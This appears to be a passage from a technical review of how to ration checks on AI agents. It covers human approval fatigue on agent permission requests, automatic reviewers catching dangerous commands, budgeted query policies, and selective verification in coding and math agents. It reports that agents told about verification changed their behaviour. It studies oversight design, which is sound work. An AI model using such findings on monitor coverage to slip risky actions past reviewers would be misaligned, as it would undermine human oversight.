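Field data suggest that approval fatigue is real but only part of the problem. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a study with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic reviewer caught 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

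The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less at stake than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic reviewer. Even so, 17% early in a session is below the minimum of 20% in Turan's model, so rest alone wouldn't make these reviewers reliable. What the reviewer sees may matter more. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, but only 3% of requests for single actions. This gap suggests that people consider a few substantial decisions more carefully, although the two kinds of request also differ in how often they deserve rejection. In the billing job, one review of the correction plan and the finished script may therefore be more useful than a dozen requests to approve single commands.

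## Does planning ahead beat a simple threshold in tests?

In theory, planning ahead adds little once an operator has a sensible threshold. With the billing job's history, the best online policy averaged 8% more than a single 8-hour threshold. Di and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave agents a limited number of queries to use over a simulated week.

### A week of rationed queries

In their main test, PM-Bench, the agent is given instructions such as releasing an order once its inspection status changes to "passed". To find out whether a condition like this has been met, the agent has to query a clock, a calendar or a status page, and each query uses one unit of the budget. These queries check the outside world instead of the agent's own steps, but the choice is still whether to use the budget now or save it for later. The score, given here out of 100, is F1, which combines the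 share of the agent's actions that were right with the share of required actions that it took.

The BudgetPM system has two policies. Both score each available query using only information the agent has before making the query, and propose it if its score reaches a threshold. A separate program enforces the weekly cap and a limit of two queries per step.

- **Static** looks only at the current step. It learns from replays of 20 past weeks, in which the label for each query is whether its result would have improved the agent's decision at that step. Di and colleagues set the threshold so that the number of queries in past weeks would match a target, much as Arnosti and Ma recommend for a single threshold.
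- **Sequential** learns when to save. For each past week, a dynamic programme that can see the whole week finds the affordable schedule with the highest F1. The label is whether a query belongs to that schedule. Sequential also sees how much budget is left, how far the week has gone and how many queries it made recently. In a new week it can't see the future, so it can only imitate the kind of choice that worked before.

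Myopic, a control policy, uses the same inputs, model type and past weeks as Sequential, but it learned to imitate a schedule that picks the best queries at each step and ignores later ones. The difference between the two policies therefore comes from what they learned to imitate.

The other competing methods combine Static's score with a simple timing rule. Periodic spaces its queries evenly. Deadline does too, but gives priority to the clock when a task's time window is open. A third rule also waits longer between queries when nothing has changed. Pacing adjusts the threshold to the budget and time remaining, like the rule from the prophet section that checks the top share of steps.

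### When the cap leaves room

On 30 new weeks, Static made far fewer queries than an agent without a cap and lost almost nothing:

| Weekly cap | Queries made | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| 84 | 61.4 | 81.4 |
| 126 | 89.5 | 81.9 |
| 168 | 113.2 | 82.0 |
| None, every relevant query | 195.0 | 82.0 |

At the two loosest caps, Static kept 99.9% and 100% of the uncapped score with 54% and 42% fewer queries. These caps never blocked a query that had passed the threshold, so the savings came from skipping useless queries, not from timing. The choice of queries mattered a great deal. With a cap of 126, random selection made 105 queries and scored 69.6, well below Static's score with 31. A more complex scoring model outscored Static by at most 0.6 points at the same number of queries.

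Pacing uses more of the query budget than Static does. In a separate set of 30 weeks with a cap of 42 queries, Pacing made 41 queries and reached an F1 of 77.0, while Static made 31 and reached 76.0. At caps of 126 and 168, Pacing made 21 and 15 more queries than Static without improving F1.

Pacing did better on GoodAI, a second benchmark where each query asks a verifier whether a message matches a stored instruction. At the two loosest caps, pacing raised accuracy from 94.6% to 96.7% and from 95.1% to 97.1%, and added less than half a query per run. Pacing needs an estimate of how long the run will last. Di and colleagues gave it the exact length on PM-Bench and the typical length of past runs on GoodAI.

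Static also ran on other models without retraining. With a cap of 126, it made 91 queries a week with Llama-3-8B, the model it was trained on, and 122 with Qwen3-14B. The score also rose, from 81.1 to 88.5, so the policy still worked. But the same threshold may produce a different number of queries when an operator changes the agent's model.

### When the cap is tight

Di and colleagues then cut the cap to 10 or 21 queries a week, in two tests of 30 new weeks each. These are the average F1 scores over both tests:

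| Policy | 10 queries | 21 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 56.4 | 59.2 |
| Static | 62.3 | 69.6 |
| Deadline | 62.9 | 70.5 |
| Myopic | 63.5 | 71.5 |
| Pacing, with thresholds reset for tight caps | 64.4 | 71.6 |
| Sequential | 65.1 | 72.5 |

Sequential beat Deadline, the best of the three timed schedules, by 1.92 to 2.58 points. To match Sequential's F1 and its share of events caught on time, Deadline needed 15 queries instead of 10, and about 25 instead of 21.

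Pacing did better than Static, trailing Sequential by only 0.36 to 1.15 points, and in one of the four comparisons the 95% interval included zero. Static was at a disadvantage because it reused the threshold meant for 42 queries. With a cap of 10 queries, it used them all up less than a third of the way through the week. Pacing had the same problem until Di and colleagues added higher thresholds for the tight caps, after which it closed about 70% of the gap between Static and Sequential. An operator can therefore get most of the benefit of planning by setting the threshold to suit the budget.

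At looser caps, Sequential had no clear lead. In the second test, with 42 queries allowed, pacing scored 76.7 to Sequential's 75.8, but it made 1.4 more queries.

Evenly spaced queries did worst by a wide margin. Each query shows one source at one moment, so an agent on a fixed schedule can miss an event or learn of it too late. Even spacing suited the GPT-6 Astra interval test better because each check there covered every step since the previous check.

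### How much a perfect schedule could add

Di and colleagues measured the value of timing alone by comparing two schedules that no real agent could follow. Both use information about what every available query would reveal at the current step. The greedy schedule uses only that information, while the perfect schedule also uses information about the rest of the week. With the same number of queries, the perfect schedule led by 0.74 points at a cap of 10 and 0.37 at a cap of 21, but had no lead at caps of 31 and 42.

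Judging the current query well matters far more than planning ahead. On an earlier set of weeks, the perfect schedule beat Static by 4.6 points at a cap of 10 and 7.9 at a cap of 21. Timing accounted for only 0.6 and 0.3 of those points, and the rest came from knowing what each query would reveal now. A real score can't recover all of that, because it is a prediction made before the query is run. But an operator with this kind of work should improve the weak score before building a planner.

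Sequential led Myopic by 1.4 to 1.8 points at the cap of 10, about twice the perfect schedule's lead over the greedy one. Both learned policies misjudge some queries, and imitating full-week schedules may also have corrected some of Sequential's errors, so its lead over Myopic doesn't measure foresight alone.

Timing probably matters so little here because F1 counts every event equally. Useful opportunities were also spread almost evenly over the week, so missing a late one usually lowers the score no more than missing an early one. In the worst-case theory, the rising threshold's factor falls to 1 when all values are equal, and the operator can spend the budget as opportunities arrive. In the billing job, where values range from 1 to 20, an operator who knew each current value but ignored the future would collect only 7 of the possible 36 hours. Planning could help much more in work like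 that, which PM-Bench doesn't test.

The benchmark also meets two conditions of the knapsack problem that most agent work doesn't:

- Its events come at set times, whatever the agent queries.
- The values of queries at the same step almost always add up. Di and colleagues compared 4,709 pairs, and in 99.5% of them the joint effect equalled the sum of the separate effects.

### More demand with the same budget

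Planning should help more when more events compete for the same queries. To test this, Di and colleagues kept the cap at 21 and added 21 opportunities to each week, using 240 pairs of new weeks:

| | Normal demand | Added demand |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect schedule's lead over greedy | 0 | 0.65 |
| Sequential's lead over Myopic | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Sequential's F1 | 71.7 | 57.5 |

The added demand gave perfect scheduling an advantage. The evidence that it increased the learned policy's advantage is weaker. Sequential's lead over Myopic grew by 0.43 points, but the 95% interval, −0.06 to 0.92, includes zero. Sequential also made almost one more query per week than Myopic in both conditions, which could explain part of its lead.

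When demand increased, F1 fell by about 14 points and Sequential beat Myopic by less than one point, so planning recovered very little of the loss. In the tight-cap tests, raising the cap from 10 to 21 improved even Static by about 7 points. An operator with this kind of shortage would gain more from a larger budget than from a better schedule.

### A fixed threshold in coding agents

The system that Zou and colleagues built for coding agents has no budget to plan. It compares alternative actions whenever the current one scores below a fixed threshold, however many comparisons it has already made. On the 500 SWE-Bench Verified tasks, this solved more than comparing at every step. With the trained verifier, it also solved more than letting a model choose among three whole runs for the MiniMax agent, and almost exactly as many for the DeepSeek agent, in both cases at less than a third of the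 cost. Each cell gives the share of steps checked, the share of tasks solved and the cost relative to no checking:

| Strategy | MiniMax-M2.7 agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0%, 75.5%, 1.00 | 0%, 72.6%, 1.00 |
| Selected steps, trained verifier | 3.4%, 77.2%, 1.09 | 3.6%, 74.3%, 1.13 |
| Selected steps, untrained verifier | 12.6%, 76.9%, 1.20 | 8.0%, 73.6%, 1.17 |
| Every step, small untrained verifier | 100%, 76.4%, 2.26 | 100%, 72.5%, 2.03 |
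| Every step, agent's own model | 100%, 75.3%, 3.35 | 100%, 72.7%, 3.99 |
| Three whole runs, a model picks one | –, 75.9%, 3.50 | –, 74.3%, 4.19 |
| Three whole runs, a perfect judge picks one | –, 82.2%, 3.00 | –, 80.6%, 3.00 |

The DeepSeek result is easier to trust than the MiniMax result, for which Zou and colleagues chose each verifier's threshold on 202 tasks that are also in the test set. For DeepSeek they used one threshold throughout, and the solve rate was still 1.7 points higher with the trained verifier than with no checking, with reported margins of 0.5 and 1.0 points.

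One trained version checked 0.45% of steps with MiniMax, or about one check for every five runs, and still scored 76.9%. Over 500 tasks, that is roughly 100 checks and seven more tasks solved than by the unchecked agent. The unchecked agent's margin of error is also about seven tasks, so chance could explain the gain.

More checking sometimes lowered the share of tasks solved. The agent solved 68.5% of the 202 tasks without checks, 72.3% when the verifier checked fewer than 1% of steps, and 67.2% when the same verifier checked every step. In a knapsack problem, a larger budget never hurts because every item has a value of at least zero, but a check by a weak verifier can have negative value if it replaces a good action with a worse one.

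The placement of checks may matter as well as their number. In an earlier trial by Zou and colleagues, an agent that compared alternatives at every fifth step solved 75.0% of tasks at 1.39 times the baseline cost. An agent that compared them only in the final phase of the run solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the baseline cost, with a fifth as many checks. Each version was run only once, so the difference of eight tasks is weak evidence. The reported cost also excludes the model that identified each phase. The trial does not test the checkpoint law, because each comparison covered a single action and no check could trigger a rollback.

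Telling the agent about the checks hurt performance more. When the agent knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals and was told to vary them, it solved only 69% to 70% of tasks. It used its early steps differently, which is another way a checking rule can change the run.

Runs didn't become short enough to offset the checks either. By Zou and colleagues' formula, using the agent's own model to compare at every step breaks even only if runs become 66% shorter, but the largest reduction they measured was 19%. If the operator checks 5% of steps, the required reduction falls to 9%, or 3% if the verifier is free.

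Using a perfect judge to choose among three finished runs, as in the last row, solved far more tasks than any step-level method. If the strong verifier is an engineer or a complete test suite, reviewing three finished runs may use the budget better than reviewing single steps. However, the quoted cost excludes the judge, and the approach works only when the agent can try three times without doing lasting harm.

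### Choosing how many candidates to verify

In mathematical reasoning, Qu rationed checks among candidate steps. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, proposes several next steps for a problem, and a second trained model serves as the verifier. The system spends its verifier calls in three stages:

1. Ordinary code rejects steps that are malformed or contradict known facts. This uses no verifier calls.
2. A learned score ranks the remaining steps by how promising they look.
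3. The system verifies the top few. The number depends on how much the scores vary at that point.

Each stage improved the results on 500 problems from MATH:

| Version | Verifier calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verify every candidate | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Reject invalid steps first | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Also rank, and verify a fixed number | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Also vary the number | 44.8 | 55.2% |

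Beam search, which keeps the four best partial solutions at each stage, reached 51.8% with 64 verifier calls, compared with 42.4% for choosing the best of 64 complete answers. Going from 64 calls to 44.8 is a 30% reduction, not the 44% given in Qu's summary.

This rule is also local. Qu's formal problem description includes the remaining budget, but the formula for the number of candidates to verify doesn't use it, so the system spends as freely on an early step as on a late one. The formula also seems to conflict with its explanation. Qu argues that candidates with similar scores deserve more verification, but the formula assigns more calls when scores are spread out, unless its constant β is negative. An operator copying the rule should test both positive and negative values of β.

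*Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) describes a controller that divides a user-set budget among searching for solutions, sampling more answers and verifying them. The controller estimates how uncertain the current answer is and how much each use of computation would improve reliability, and it stops early when further work seems unlikely to help. Patel tested it with GPT-5 and GPT-4o on two sets of mathematics problems, questions that need several facts, and programming tasks. At the same level of reliability, it used less computation than fixed-depth search, repeated sampling or constant verification, with comparable accuracy. Those three methods all follow a fixed plan, so the result shows that adapting to the problem helps, but it doesn't show whether saving checks for later does.

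*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, 2026) studies agents with hard caps on both tool calls and generated text. A controller scores each possible search action by the value of the information it might bring, and a second stage determines when the agent commits to an answer.

### How close these systems come to the theory

None of these systems directly uses a knapsack threshold or a prophet inequality. Zou and colleagues set one threshold by trial. BudgetPM finds its perfect schedule by solving a problem much like a knapsack, but only for past weeks. In new weeks it uses a statistical imitation of that schedule, without a guarantee. BudgetPM's pacing rule comes closest to the online theory. Selective Strong Verification by Kiyani and colleagues, and the version for several verifiers by Hajihashemi and Shen, adjust their thresholds to meet error targets instead of a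 budget. ADP-HT uses a shadow price, but mainly to divide money among many tasks.

Other work applies the same mathematics to different decisions. *R^3-Bench* (2026) gives a model six problems and one shared budget. It uses a knapsack problem only to evaluate the model's choices, solving it afterwards to find how many problems the best division of the budget could have solved. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) treats choosing which answer, and which of its properties, to verify next as a bandit problem. Its algorithm certifies nearly as many answers as any method could, except near certain critical budgets. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies stopping rules to sampling answers.

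The nearest test of a rule with a competitive guarantee comes from Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*. Their operator draws complete answers from a model until one passes a strong check, paying for each answer and each check. Suppose the operator knows the chance h that an answer with a given weak score will pass. The best rule is then to check an answer if h is above a threshold τ, which solves

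(price of a check) × average of max(h − τ, 0) = τ × (price of an answer)

For example, suppose a check costs 1 and producing an answer costs 0.1. One answer in five has a 50% chance of passing, and the others have a 5% chance. The threshold is then one-third, so the operator checks only the answers with a 50% chance. On average, success takes ten answers and two checks, for a total cost of 3. Checking every answer would raise the average cost to about 7.9.

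In practice the operator doesn't know these chances. ADAP, an algorithm by Dughmi and colleagues, requires only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. It draws a batch of answers, checks the highest-scoring ones, and roughly doubles its spending each round until an answer passes. Its expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best rule that is given the chances but not which answers are right.

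As with the advertising auctions, the rule did much better in tests than its guarantee. Dughmi and colleagues tested it on problems the model had answered correctly at least once. To solve all of them, a fixed policy needed at least 2.9 times as much budget as ADAP on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming problems. When limited to the same budget as ADAP, the fixed policy succeeded in 74.4% of trials on mathematics and 88% on programming.

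These results don't show whether a competitive rule would work within an agent run. ADAP's operator can reject an answer and draw another from the same source, so skipping a check does little harm. In the billing job, the agent builds on whatever the operator lets pass. ADAP also doesn't limit the number of checks, so its operator has no reason to save any for later.

### What a direct test would need

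No published study appears to have tested a knapsack or prophet rule on the steps of real agent runs. A useful test would give every rule the same weak score and the same hard cap, as Di and colleagues did, so that only the timing of the checks differs. It could allow three checks per run and compare the worst-case thresholds, a threshold set from past runs, the best online policy, pacing, and checking just before irreversible steps.

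The tasks would need errors with very different consequences. A test that counts every failure equally, as PM-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified do, leaves out much of the variation in value that makes it worthwhile to save a check for later. The researchers would also need to estimate the value of a check at each step by replaying runs with a repair and with a placebo, as Canale and Soulis did.

The test should have two parts. In the first, researchers apply the rules to recorded runs whose values stay fixed. They can then compare each rule with the hindsight optimum and see whether the guarantees hold when the operator has only a noisy score. In the second, the agent continues from each repair, and researchers measure the total harm left at the end of the run. A rule that does well in the first part and badly in the second would have failed because checks change the run, not because of its timing.

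Such a test would also have to be large. If about 75% of runs succeed, the test needs about 29,000 independent runs per rule to reliably detect a difference of one percentage point between two rules, by the usual statistical standards. A difference of three points takes about 3,300. Starting both rules from the same saved states would reduce the number of runs needed, because much of the variation between runs would cancel out.
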